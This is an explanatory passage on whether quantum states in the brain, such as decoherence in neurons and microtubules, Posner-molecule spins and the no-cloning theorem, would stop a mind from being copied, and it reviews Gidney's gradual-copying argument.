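None of these obstacles shows that physical law forbids the measurement. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so erasing 100 billion bits a second would take only 0.3 nanowatts, about a hundred-millionth of the heat allowance. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to record the whole brain from inside it, which is a large engineering problem. Short recordings could also release heat at a higher rate, because tissue takes two or three minutes to reach its final temperature. By Marblestone and colleagues' figures for blood flow and heat capacity, a one-second recording could release heat at about a hundred times the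 steady allowance before warming the brain by 2°C, and most estimates of how long a single experience lasts are shorter than one second.

Spikes are only part of what a duplicate would need. Parfit's second machine, which leaves the traveller alive, would also have to read the wiring of a living brain. Light travels only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before scattering. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole head, but Marblestone and colleagues estimate that when it uses water, it can't resolve details smaller than about 40 micrometres, roughly a hundred times the width of a synapse, because water molecules drift during the measurement. A probe other than light or water might do better, but so far every map of synapses across a whole brain has required killing the animal.

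## Does the brain use quantum states that a scan would miss?

A scan of a brain's wiring, chemistry and firing would miss any quantum state that the brain kept isolated from its surroundings. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying a mind only if the mind depends on such a state.

To prevent duplication, a quantum state in the brain would have to last long enough to influence a neuron, about a millisecond or more, and affect what the person experiences. It would also have to be a state that nobody could prepare by a known procedure. This rules out most chemical bonds, whose electrons settle into a known state by themselves.

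### A neuron that is both firing and resting

The best-known estimate of how long quantum states last in the brain comes from the cosmologist Max Tegmark. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), he calculated how quickly a neuron's surroundings would destroy a superposition of the neuron firing and resting.

The number of sodium ions that cross a neuron's membrane when it fires is roughly

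N = πdLf × ε₀ΔU/(qh).

The first part, πdLf, is the area of the axon's bare surface. Tegmark took the length L to be 10 centimetres, the diameter d to be 10 micrometres and the uninsulated fraction f to be one-thousandth. The second part is the number of ions per unit area needed to change the voltage by ΔU, about 0.1 volts, across a membrane of thickness h, 8 nanometres. Here q is the charge of one ion and ε₀ is the electric constant. Multiplying the two parts gives about a million ions. If the neuron is firing and resting at once, each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart.

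Other particles keep hitting the ions. At body temperature, a water molecule or an ion behaves like a wave about 0.03 nanometres long, which is hundreds of times shorter than the distance between the two places. A single collision therefore reveals where the sodium ion was, which is enough to destroy its superposition. One ion's superposition lasts about as long as the gap between collisions, 1/(nσv), where n is the number of surrounding particles per unit volume, σ is the target area the ion presents to them and v is their speed. With N ions in superposition, a collision with any one of them is enough, so the time is

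τ ≈ 1/(Nnσv).

Tegmark estimated that collisions with other ions or with water would each destroy a quantum superposition in a neuron in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The electric pull of nearby ions would take about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. He compared these times with brain processes that take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds.

Some of his simplifications were crude. He used the force between charges in empty space, which water weakens about eightyfold. But an ion in water keeps its velocity for 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and dividing that by a million ions gives 10⁻²⁰ seconds again. He also ignored that the membrane's material increases the charge it stores, so he probably undercounted the ions about tenfold, and correcting that would shorten the time.

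Tegmark thought that people who expected brains to preserve quantum states had confused losing energy with decoherence, the loss of quantum behaviour. A water molecule that hits a much heavier object takes away a tiny share of the object's momentum but nearly all the information about where the object is. An object can therefore move almost without friction and still decohere immediately.

The result is good news for anyone trying to copy a brain, because it confirms that a neuron's firing is a robust record.

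Some quantum theories of mind accept that decoherence occurs in the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which reuses Tegmark's title. In Stapp's theory, decoherence turns the brain's state into a mixture of essentially classical states, and mental effort then influences what the brain does. The no-cloning theorem allows a machine to copy this kind of mixture, so a quantum theory of mind does not automatically protect minds from copying.

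### Could microtubules hold out longer?

If Penrose and Hameroff's theory is correct, the brain uses quantum states that a scan could not copy exactly, because of the no-cloning theorem. The theory places these states in microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide with walls made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the original version, each tubulin molecule can have two shapes, which serve as the 0 and 1 of a qubit. Many tubulins enter a joint superposition and carry out a quantum computation.

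Penrose proposed that gravity ends the computation. A mass in two places at once would bend space-time in two different ways, and he thinks such a state is unstable and collapses by itself after a time

t = ħ/E,

where E is the gravitational energy needed to pull the two versions of the mass apart. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and it leaves the tubulins in definite states that influence the neuron. The theory's name, orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, refers to this collapse. A larger superposition collapses sooner. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that the theory at first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

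If this is right, a scanner that arrived between collapses would meet an unknown joint state of billions of proteins. But the state must survive its surroundings until gravity acts. Tegmark tested a related model, in which a kink travels along the tube, reversing the electric polarity of the tubulins as it passes. The kink carries a charge of about 1,000 electrons. If it is in two places at once, nearby ions feel a different pull from each, which destroys the superposition in a time

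τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s).

Here, a is the distance to the nearest ion outside the tube, m is that ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the kink's charge in units of the electron's charge q, g is the constant in Coulomb's law, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. With a and s both close to the tube's width, the time is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross even a short microtubule.

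Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that nobody had proposed this model. They agreed that neurons were unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and resting, and said that Orch OR did not need them to be. They then changed three things in the microtubule calculation:

- The distance s became about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the size of an atomic nucleus, because the theory requires each nucleus to be displaced only by about its own width. This alone lengthens the time about ten million times.
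- They treated tubulin as an electric dipole, with separated positive and negative charge, because ions in the cell fluid largely cancel its net charge.
- They allowed for the way water and protein weaken electric forces, using a factor of 10.

The new estimate was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still too short for a rhythm of 25 milliseconds. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, they assumed that a gel of the protein actin forms around bundles of microtubules and orders the nearby water, which would keep ions that disturb the quantum state ten times further away. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply might sustain the state, much as a power source sustains a laser. They cited evidence that water becomes ordered near such surfaces, but no measurement showing that this protects a quantum state.

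The corrected time depends mostly on the tiny value of s. A superposition of two almost identical arrangements lasts longer because both affect their surroundings in nearly the same way. For the same reason, it is hard to see how a neuron could respond to the difference between them. The change of shape has to become larger at some point. Hagan and colleagues estimate that the whole protein moves about a tenth of its radius, or roughly a quarter of a nanometre. Using that distance would shorten their estimate of the time by a factor of more than 100,000, to less than a billionth of a second.

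They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes quantum states disappear faster as the temperature falls, whereas in practice cold preserves them. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, showed that the formula applies only when each nearby ion occupies a small region. Close to absolute zero, an ion's wave spreads out too far for that, and a different formula applies, which gives longer times in the cold. The objection therefore doesn't affect the estimate at body temperature. When Rosa and Faber put Tegmark's distances into the dipole formula, they got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. (Their summary table lists 10⁻¹⁶, but the formula supports the longer time.) They concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, though they thought the brain might use quantum states in some other way.

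Tegmark assumed that each disturbance is independent of the last. In *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, Dewan (2026) calculated the decoherence time for surroundings with a memory, where disturbances remain correlated for a time τ꜀. When τ꜀ is longer than Tegmark's decoherence time τ, the new decoherence time is roughly the geometric mean of the two, √(τ × τ꜀). Dewan concluded that neurons remain classical but that quantum effects in microtubules cannot be ruled out from first principles.

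However, the formula does not help Orch OR much. To stretch a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds to one millisecond, the memory would have to last 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Dewan estimates that the memory of the fluid in neurons lasts at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, and suggests that the memory in microtubules is several orders of magnitude longer. Even a memory of a microsecond would give a decoherence time of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

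In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025) calculated that quantum states could last about 10⁻⁶ seconds in a model where the ordered water inside the tube interacts strongly with its walls. They propose ways of testing this with light. They do not adopt Penrose and Hameroff's account of consciousness, but aim to explain how energy takes an efficient path along a microtubule. They think even a few hundred femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each) could be enough for that.

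Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* that recent versions of Orch OR place the superposition in the way tubulin's electrons shift when excited, rather than in the protein's shape. They also note that an experiment has ruled out a rival theory of collapse by the physicist Lajos Diósi, which predicted that collapsing matter would emit radiation. Penrose's version predicts no such radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out. Ma and Wang report that Orch OR now allows collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, each involving about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Slower brain rhythms would come from interference between microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies, like the beat between two notes that are nearly in tune.

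The shorter time is easier to reconcile with decoherence, but it makes the no-cloning theorem less of an obstacle to copying the brain. If each superposition ends within 10⁻⁷ seconds, the brain must store anything that lasts longer in some other form, which a scanner may be able to read.

### Phosphorus spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher accepted that a wet environment destroys most quantum states and looked for an exception. In *Quantum Cognition* (Fisher, 2015), he settled on the spins of atomic nuclei, which interact very weakly with their surroundings. A nucleus with a spin greater than 1/2 is still vulnerable because the changing electric fields in water affect it. Among the common elements and ions in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have nuclei with a spin of exactly 1/2. Fisher chose phosphorus and worked out how it might carry information:

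1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, an ion with two phosphorus atoms, into two phosphate ions. The two nuclei are identical particles, so quantum rules link their spins to the way the ion rotates. Fisher calculated that the enzyme would split the ion almost only when the spins are in the entangled state (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, called a singlet. The two phosphates then separate but stay entangled.
2. Six phosphates and nine calcium ions form a cluster called a Posner molecule, Ca₉(PO₄)₆. Almost all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so the cluster shelters the phosphorus spins. Two Posner molecules that share an entangled pair are themselves entangled.
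3. Neurons take in Posner molecules when they recycle synaptic vesicles.
4. Two Posner molecules can bind only if their spin states match in a particular way, so binding acts as a measurement. The bound pair then dissolves and releases calcium, which makes the neuron release more transmitter. Because the molecules are entangled with others elsewhere, distant neurons would fire in a correlated way.

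A single phosphate ion in water keeps its spin state for only about a second, but Fisher expected a Posner molecule to keep its spin state much longer. The magnetism of nearby water would turn the molecule's phosphorus spins about 1,000 times a second, but the molecule tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so most of the effect averages out. The spin state should then last about 10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ seconds, or roughly a day. A later estimate by Fisher and others raised this to 21 days.

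Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, pointed out that the six phosphorus nuclei in each molecule also disturb one another, which reduces the longest possible lifetime to 37 minutes. Entanglement between a particular pair is briefer, because weak interactions through the molecule's electrons spread it among the other ten spins. Within a second, the chance of finding the original pair in the singlet state drops to 1/4, the value for random spins. The pair counts as entangled only when that chance is above 1/2, which then happens only occasionally. They also expected the real lifetime to be much shorter than 37 minutes, because Posner molecules might stick to proteins, meet dissolved oxygen or swap phosphates with the surrounding water.

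In *The Biological Qubit* (2022), Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues repeated the calculation for 102 possible structures of the Posner molecule taken from computer simulations. In 95 per cent of them, the entanglement vanished in less than a second. In the most favourable case, it came back briefly after 119 seconds. A smaller cluster, with four phosphates instead of six, kept its entanglement for hundreds of seconds, so Fisher's idea might work better with this cluster. But nobody has yet investigated whether it exists in the body, and experimenters have not unambiguously observed even a single isolated Posner molecule.

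Other steps are also in doubt. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) reviews models suggesting that splitting pyrophosphate creates and maintains entanglement inefficiently. In *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, Adams and Petruccione (2025) think that Fisher's theory lacks a convincing way for spins to affect a neuron's chemistry, because the binding in step 4 seems to depend on a symmetry that Posner molecules may not have.

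| System | Estimated time | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | Tegmark | A million ions on both sides of the membrane |
| Kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ seconds | Tegmark | Two positions at least 24 nanometres apart |
| Microtubule with ordered water inside | 10⁻⁶ seconds | Mavromatos and colleagues | Strong interaction between the water and the walls |
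| Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | Hagan and colleagues | Nuclei displaced by about their own width |
| Tubulin in two shapes, shielded | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds | Hagan and colleagues | Actin gel and ordered water keep ions away |
| Posner molecule | about a day | Fisher | Only nearby water disturbs the spins |
| Posner molecule | at most 37 minutes | Player and Hore | A rigid, symmetrical molecule in pure water |
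| Entangled pair in two Posner molecules | usually under a second | Agarwal and colleagues | Realistic, mostly irregular structures |

All these times are calculated, not measured. Even the pessimistic estimates for Posner molecules allow a spin state to outlast a nerve impulse, so phosphorus is a more serious candidate than microtubules on timing alone.

If Fisher is right, the enzyme produces a known singlet state, so the builders of a duplicate could make new singlets with the same enzyme. They would lack the history of the original singlets, meaning which molecules share entanglement and how their spins have changed since. The no-cloning theorem could prevent only that history from being copied.

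Tegmark also argued that if different experiences correspond to different patterns of neural firing, any long-lived quantum system in the brain can affect experience only by interacting with neurons, and that this interaction makes it decohere. In Fisher's scheme, this happens when the Posner molecules bind and release their calcium. The spins would then influence which experience comes next without being part of the present one. A duplicate without the right spins could therefore share the original's conscious state at the moment of copying, but its neurons might later fire with different probabilities. The argument would fail if experience depended directly on the spins, but Fisher's proposal is about how the brain processes information and does not require that.

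### Light in microtubules

Laboratory experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules. Gassab and colleagues describe studies in which energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, further than classical models predict. According to Ma and Wang, the excitation lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shortened the distance it travelled. In another experiment, networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans, the parts of the protein that absorb ultraviolet light, released light collectively, which made the microtubules glow more efficiently than their separate parts would. Gassab and colleagues mention that the effect might help protect cells from ultraviolet damage.

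The researchers worked mostly with microtubules outside living brains and supplied the ultraviolet light themselves. An excitation that lasts 10⁻⁸ seconds is also far shorter than a nerve impulse, which lasts about a millisecond. The experiments would matter for copying a mind only if they showed that such excitations arise in a working brain without external light, and that a person's experience depends on the excitations' particular quantum state.

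Ma and Wang also cite work in which researchers changed how cultured neurons fired by driving their microtubules at resonant frequencies. This suggests that microtubules can influence firing. But vibrations can be entirely classical, and a duplicate with the same microtubules would vibrate in the same way.

### Microtubule drugs and anaesthesia

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics work at least partly by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules, so a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay unconsciousness. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which researchers gave rats one such drug, epothilone B, and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. The researchers judged a rat unconscious when it lost its righting reflex, meaning it no longer turned over when placed on its back. The treated rats were harder to anaesthetise. Another study broadly replicated the result in mice with different microtubule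 drugs. A third found that surgical patients who had received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that also act on microtubules, had altered sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics.

Ma and Wang think these results strengthen the case that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but they call for larger, preregistered studies in independent laboratories. The patient study is the hardest to interpret, since cancer and chemotherapy affect the body in many other ways.

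The design of these studies cannot separate a quantum role for microtubules from a classical one. Neurons use microtubules as tracks for moving supplies along their branches, and a drug that changes this traffic could change an animal's response to an anaesthetic without any superposition. A stronger test would compare many anaesthetics. The dose needed to cause unconsciousness depends closely on how well an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, and if the quantum explanation is right, the amount by which each one weakens quantum signals in microtubules should follow the same pattern. Ma and Wang report that only a computer model has shown this so far. Even if experiments confirmed it, they would show only that consciousness needs some quantum process in microtubules, not that it needs an unknown quantum state, which a scanner could not copy.

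### Xenon, lithium and calcium isotopes

Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry but different nuclear masses, and often different spins. If nuclear spins matter in the brain, swapping isotopes should have effects that ordinary chemistry cannot explain.

Ma and Wang report that two isotopes of the anaesthetic gas xenon differ in strength as anaesthetics. The nucleus of xenon-129 has a spin, while that of xenon-132 has none. The classical explanation, that their electron clouds differ in how easily they distort, does not account for this. Nuclear spin could have an effect through radical pairs, which are pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron. A nearby nuclear spin can alter the combined spin of the two electrons and so change which chemical products form. Adams and Petruccione estimate that radical pairs last on the order of microseconds. Ma and Wang add that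 differences in how the body absorbs the gas or how it binds to proteins could also be responsible.

A radical-pair effect would be a quantum effect on consciousness, but it would not prevent copying. The nuclear spins in a dose of xenon point in random directions, and the effect comes from an average over huge numbers of them. A mass spectrometer can reliably identify which isotope is present, and the builders of a duplicate would only need to use the same one.

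Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has a closer connection with Fisher's theory. Adams and Petruccione describe the suggestion that a lithium ion could replace the central calcium in a Posner molecule, where its spin would disturb the phosphorus spins. The two stable isotopes should disturb them differently because lithium-6 has a spin of 1 and lithium-7 a spin of 3/2. In rodents, the isotopes have affected mothers' behaviour towards their young differently. Adams and Petruccione also cite a 2025 experiment in which the isotopes had different effects on how calcium phosphate forms in water, which they count as support for Fisher's theory.

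Ma and Wang are more cautious. They describe a similar effect in a test tube, which its discoverers attributed to zero-point energy, the small quantum vibration that remains in every bond even at absolute zero. Zero-point energy depends on the mass of the nucleus and not its spin, so this explanation does not require Posner molecules to store anything. Zero-point energy is also unlikely to prevent duplication, because it is the same for every lithium-6 atom in the same kind of bond. Ma and Wang add that lithium affects neurons in several ordinary ways, and that nobody has linked the behavioural differences to spins in Posner molecules.

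An experiment with calcium went against Fisher's theory. Almost all natural calcium has no nuclear spin, which is why a Posner molecule could shelter phosphorus, but the rare isotope calcium-43 does. When researchers injected a calcium-binding substance into a fluid-filled space in the brains of mice, the anaesthesia deepened. Injecting either calcium-40 or calcium-43 then reversed the effect, with no significant difference between the two. Ma and Wang think this undermines the idea that nuclear-spin entanglement matters, but they want others to repeat the experiment under different conditions. A null result is also weak evidence unless the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted difference.

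A positive result with any isotope would show that a nuclear spin can influence the brain. To show that it prevents a mind from being copied, experimenters would also have to find that two brains with the same isotopes in the same places behave differently because their spins are entangled differently. Adams and Petruccione say that experiments have not yet confirmed even the long-lived spin states that such an effect would require.

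### The MRI signals of 2022

In 2022 Kerskens and a colleague reported signs of entanglement in the brains of awake people. They borrowed the logic of a proposed test of quantum gravity, which holds that if two quantum systems become entangled only through a third, the third cannot be entirely classical. The two known systems were the spins of hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, and the third was an unknown brain process. According to Ma and Wang, the researchers used a sequence of magnetic pulses that suppresses the ordinary MRI signal. They still found small signals in time with the heartbeat, which they attributed to entangled pairs of hydrogen spins. The signals seemed to weaken when people lost consciousness, and some measures of them correlated with scores on working-memory tests.

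A published critique offered a simpler explanation. Blood flow and the brain's pulsation with each heartbeat can both change an MRI signal. Large numbers of ordinary, unentangled spins can also produce signals of this type through their combined magnetic field. The critic noted that small changes to the pulse sequence could create or remove the effect. Kerskens's team replied that its controls were adequate and asked other centres to check. According to Ma and Wang, no independent team had published a replication by April 2026.

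The signal's link with consciousness is weak evidence, because blood flow and heartbeat also change when people fall asleep or lose consciousness. Ma and Wang suggest running the same sequence on inanimate objects, where the signal should be absent, and on people under deep anaesthesia. If the signal passed those tests, it would show that something in the brain can entangle hydrogen spins, but not which process is responsible or whether anyone's thoughts depend on it. The entanglement could be a by-product of brain activity that a duplicate could do without.

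## If a mind held quantum information, could it still be copied?

The no-cloning theorem alone doesn't settle whether a mind could be copied if the brain keeps quantum states that matter to experience. Several authors conclude that the theorem would rule out copying, but a mind's actions reveal something about the state that produced them.

### The case that a quantum mind is unique

In *Quantum No-Go Theorems and Consciousness*, Georgiev (2013) assumes that the brain can sustain quantum coherence for some period, however short, and that the state of the mind during that period depends on the brain's quantum state or is identical to it. If both assumptions are true, no measurement can reveal an unknown state of mind and no process can clone it.

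Quantum states in microtubules may be too brief to support a mind, since Tegmark estimated that they last only about 0.1 picoseconds (10⁻¹³ seconds). Georgiev accepts the estimate but replies that experiments set only an upper limit on how long a conscious step lasts. People need about 30 milliseconds between two stimuli to tell which came first, but the steps behind that judgment could be far shorter, just as a monitor that refreshes 100 times a second can be driven by a much faster processor. This reply answers the objection but gives no evidence for picosecond experiences. Like the faster version of Orch OR, it also weakens the protection against copying, because a scanner might be able to read whatever lasts longer than the quantum states.

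Georgiev applies the theorem to a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. A villain, Dr Evil, is about to blow up the Earth when he receives a letter from its defenders, who never lie. They write that they have made 99 duplicates of him, all reading the same letter, and will torture any duplicate who does not surrender. Elga thinks Dr Evil should surrender because he may be a duplicate. Georgiev objects that if Dr Evil's mind is a quantum state, the defenders can't make even one duplicate. But the duplicates need only have the same experiences as Dr Evil, so this objection works only if experience depends on the exact quantum state.

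Georgiev (2020), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem*, argues from the privacy of experience that the mind depends on quantum information. In classical physics, an observer can in principle measure everything that exists, so there could be no experiences that only their owner can observe. Quantum states, like other people's experiences, are unobservable, so Georgiev identifies the mind with quantum information in the brain and treats the visible brain as a record of measurement results.

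Two things can both be unobservable without being the same thing, and known quantum states are also a problem for the argument. A physicist who prepares an electron with its spin pointing up knows its state completely and can prepare many more in the same state. On Georgiev's view every particle has some elementary experience, and the electron's would presumably still be private. If so, the privacy of experience can't come from the difficulty of finding out a state.

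Georgiev also suggests that memories are classical instructions for returning the brain to one of a set of non-overlapping quantum states. This is a large concession to the possibility of copying, because anyone can copy classical instructions, and a machine can read and copy such states.

In the latest version, *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, Georgiev (2025) repeats that no-cloning protects the mind from duplication and says that quantum effects inside ion channels would strengthen the theory. But evidence of such effects, like the microtubule experiments, would not show that the brain holds an unknown quantum state.

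The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and the microprocessor pioneer Federico Faggin reach a similar view by a different argument in *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020). They assume that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information, and that nobody can share an experience even in principle. They add that a conscious system is in a pure state, meaning one definite quantum state instead of a mixture, because a person has one experience at a time, not a spread of probable ones.

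The argument depends mainly on the assumption that experience is private. Sharing information requires copying it or, equivalently, reading it without disturbing it. Only classical information always allows this, so if experience is private in principle, its information must be quantum or otherwise nonclassical. The reasoning is sound, but the only evidence for the premise is that people do not in fact share experiences. D'Ariano and Faggin acknowledge that the stronger claim, that experiences cannot be shared even in principle, is a hypothesis.

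Their account of memory also leaves an opening for a copier. They hold that memory is classical and that only a buffer lasting about a second is quantum. By paying attention, a person may re-prepare the same quantum state several times, so that memory can record it better. The best average fidelity between the experience and its later recall is then

(M + 1)/(M + d),

where M is the number of times the state is available and d is the number of perfectly distinguishable states the system can have, which is 2 for a qubit. For ten qubits d is 1,024, so 100 repetitions give a fidelity of 0.09 and 100,000 give 0.99. A scanner that intercepted the repeated states could do as well as memory does. And someone who copied the classical memory could use it to prepare the recalled experience in another brain, as accurately as the person recalls it.

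### Gidney's reply

In 2016 a popular video argued that people whose identity depends on quantum information need not worry about being duplicated. The computer scientist Craig Gidney (2016), in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, called this kind of argument invalid. If a quantum detail never influences anything, it makes no difference to how a person behaves. Once it does influence something, it has affected a measurement, and the result reveals part of it. A copier therefore only has to wait. The procedure has four steps:

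1. Scan the brain, record its classical information, and move the n qubits that matter into a quantum computer.
2. On an ordinary computer, set up a density matrix, a table of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ numbers that describes what the operator knows about the qubits. At first it represents complete ignorance.
3. Run the brain as a simulation. Apply every operation on the qubits to the table as well, and whenever the simulated brain measures a qubit, update the table to fit the result.
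4. When the table has narrowed to a single state, use it as a recipe for making copies.

This does not violate the no-cloning theorem. The operator learns the current state, and anyone can copy a known state. She never learns the initial state, which the measurements have permanently changed.

### Learning a hidden qubit

Two qubits are enough to show how the inference works. Alice keeps a qubit in the unknown state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ on Eve's quantum computer. Eve performs the operations Alice requests and sees the measurement results. If Alice measured her qubit directly, Eve would know its new state at once. So Alice uses a second qubit, which starts each round as |0⟩, and leaves the first unmeasured.

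In each round, Eve flips the second qubit if the hidden one is 1, which produces α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. At Alice's request, she then rotates the second qubit so that measuring it gives the hidden qubit's value with probability r and the opposite value otherwise. For a rotation of 75 degrees, r is about 0.63. Eve then measures the second qubit and resets it.

The odds that the hidden qubit is 1 and not 0 start at |β|² to |α|². If the measurement gives 1, they become

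|β|² r to |α|² (1 − r),

so the result multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), or about 1.7. A result of 0 divides them by the same number. Multiplying becomes adding when we take logarithms, so the log-odds, L = log(|β|²/|α|²), move up or down by a fixed step s = log(r/(1 − r)) in each round. This is a random walk.

An ordinary random walk keeps returning to its starting point, but this one doesn't, because the chance of each step depends on where the walk already is. The probability of a 1 is |β|² r + |α|² (1 − r), which makes the average step

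(2r − 1)(2|β|² − 1)s.

The factors (2r − 1) and s always have the same sign, so the direction depends only on |β|². The walk tends upwards if 1 is more likely than 0 and downwards if 0 is more likely, so it drifts away from even odds and towards certainty. The results look just like tosses of one of two weighted coins, and enough tosses will show which one. One coin has a 63 per cent chance of giving 1, and the other has a 37 per cent chance.

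Eve doesn't know α or β, but she can start by guessing even odds and add or subtract the same steps. The gap between her log-odds and the true log-odds stays the same, but it matters less as the odds become more extreme. Suppose the true odds start at 9 to 1. After 100 rounds, the walk has typically moved about 26 steps in one direction. If it has moved towards 1, Eve's odds are about a million to one and the true odds are about nine million to one, so both descriptions put the qubit almost exactly in |1⟩. She can then prepare another qubit in |1⟩, but the original α and β are lost.

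Maassen and Kümmerer proved a general result of this kind in *Purification of quantum trajectories*. In repeated "perfect" measurement, no unknown information enters the system and the observer sees everything that leaks out. The observer's description then almost always narrows to a single pure state, unless part of the system is "dark", meaning that the results carry no information about it. Bompais, Amini and colleagues (2026) proved in *The rate of purification of quantum trajectories* that a guess that initially rules nothing out approaches the true state exponentially fast. In the example above, their bound on the average error is multiplied by 2√(r(1 − r)), or 0.966, each round, so it halves about every 20 rounds.

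Gidney's own test was harder for Eve. In each round of this four-qubit simulation, Alice puts the first qubit in an equal superposition and measures it to get a random bit. The program sometimes flips that bit at random, and if the final bit is 1, it rotates the second qubit. The second qubit influences the third, which influences the fourth, and Alice blurs the fourth before measuring it. Although Eve never sees a measurement of the second or third qubit, her table still settled on a good approximation of the true state. The random bits did not protect Alice because Eve saw the results of the measurements that created them.

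### What the procedure cannot copy

Some details may never affect a measurement. If Alice rotates the second qubit by 90 degrees, r is exactly one half, each result is a fair coin toss, and Eve learns nothing however long she watches. Gidney thinks anything still unmeasured after a month probably matters little to who a person is. That is reasonable if the copy only has to behave like the original. For Georgiev, though, experience is the quantum state itself, so a detail that never influences behaviour could still be part of experience. Eve would also struggle to know when she had finished, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever use a particular qubit.

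New entanglement with the outside world is a more serious problem. Gidney imagines that brains exchange a few thousand entangled pairs whenever they meet and later use them to check each other's identity. Each exchange brings in qubits that Eve cannot fully describe without their partners, and she cannot copy one half of an entangled pair. If the exchanges continue, her table never narrows to one state. Entanglement already present when she started is harmless, because her measurements gradually use it up.

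The third exception is the size of the calculation. The table has 4ⁿ entries, and Eve has to update them after every operation. At 16 bytes per entry, a table for 12 qubits fits in a laptop's memory, and one for 40 qubits needs about 19 trillion terabytes. At a little over 200 qubits, the table would no longer fit in the observable universe. Splitting the qubits into independent groups would help if that were possible in the brain. The calculation breaks no law of physics, but without a shortcut no computer could ever finish it for a few hundred entangled qubits, so its size is close to being an obstacle in principle.

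Eve could try to avoid the table by repeatedly running a second quantum computer from a random starting state and keeping only the runs whose results match the first computer's. But *Learnability transitions in monitored quantum dynamics via eavesdropper's classical shadows* (2023) points out that matching a record of M results, each with two possible values, takes about 2ᴹ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred results.

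Eve may also have to wait a very long time. According to the same paper, the time a system of N parts takes to reach a pure state grows either with the logarithm of N or exponentially with N, depending on the dynamics. *Les Houches lectures on random quantum circuits and monitored quantum dynamics* (2026) explains that frequent measurements make the state pure quickly, but when measurements are rare, interactions scramble information across the whole system faster than the measurements can extract it. If the time doubled with every qubit, 100 qubits measured once a picosecond would take 40 billion years to reach a pure state.

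Adding artificial noise to a calculation can make some properties of a quantum system easier to learn. Singh, Vasseur and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-state learnability transitions in monitored noisy quantum dynamics*, found that an eavesdropper who does this can efficiently learn a system's total charge, which the dynamics conserve. But the total charge is only one number, and a copy of the mind might need the whole state.

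These obstacles may not protect the minds that D'Ariano and Faggin describe. They observe that someone who looks at an unfamiliar scene for a second can afterwards answer only about a dozen yes-or-no questions better than chance, and infer that the quantum buffer holds few qubits. Eve could track a dozen qubits on a laptop. They also say that a conscious system can interact with its surroundings only classically, which rules out new entanglement, and that its choices appear as classical outcomes. If Eve could record every outcome, their theory would nearly meet the conditions of Maassen and Kümmerer's theorem, and the no-cloning theorem would gradually stop protecting the mind's current state.

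### What moving the brain into a computer assumes

The procedure begins only after someone has moved the brain's quantum information into a quantum computer. Teleportation could do this, but the original brain would lose the information. The whole process would therefore move the traveller first, as Parfit's first machine does, and copy them only later.

The move also assumes that someone has found the qubits that matter and can extract them before they decohere. Eve then knows which operations act on the qubits, because she carries them out, and she can record all the information that leaves them. An observer of living tissue lacks both advantages. In a skull, every passing water molecule can carry off information that nobody records. Bompais and colleagues note that when the observer misses some of the results, the state typically does not become pure. The exact procedure would therefore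 fail on a brain left in place, even in principle, unless someone could record all the information that escaped.

An adequate copy might not need to match the brain's quantum state exactly. If ordinary noise in the brain keeps shifting that state without changing the person, any state within the range of the noise would do, and someone copying the brain could stop measuring long before their record of the state was exact.

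People also dispute whether any software copy would be conscious. Eve could avoid this dispute by using her recipe to build the state into new brain tissue. But if the simulation were not conscious, she would have copied a state of the simulation that no one had experienced before.

### Programs that nobody can copy

Gidney noted that his puzzle resembles quantum copy-protection, an existing problem in cryptography. A copy-protected program is a quantum state that lets its holder calculate some function as often as they like, but not make a second state that does the same. Aaronson describes such a program as an object that interacts with the world in interesting ways while hiding the information needed to predict what it will do next. If a mind were like this, Eve could watch it for years and still be unable to copy it.

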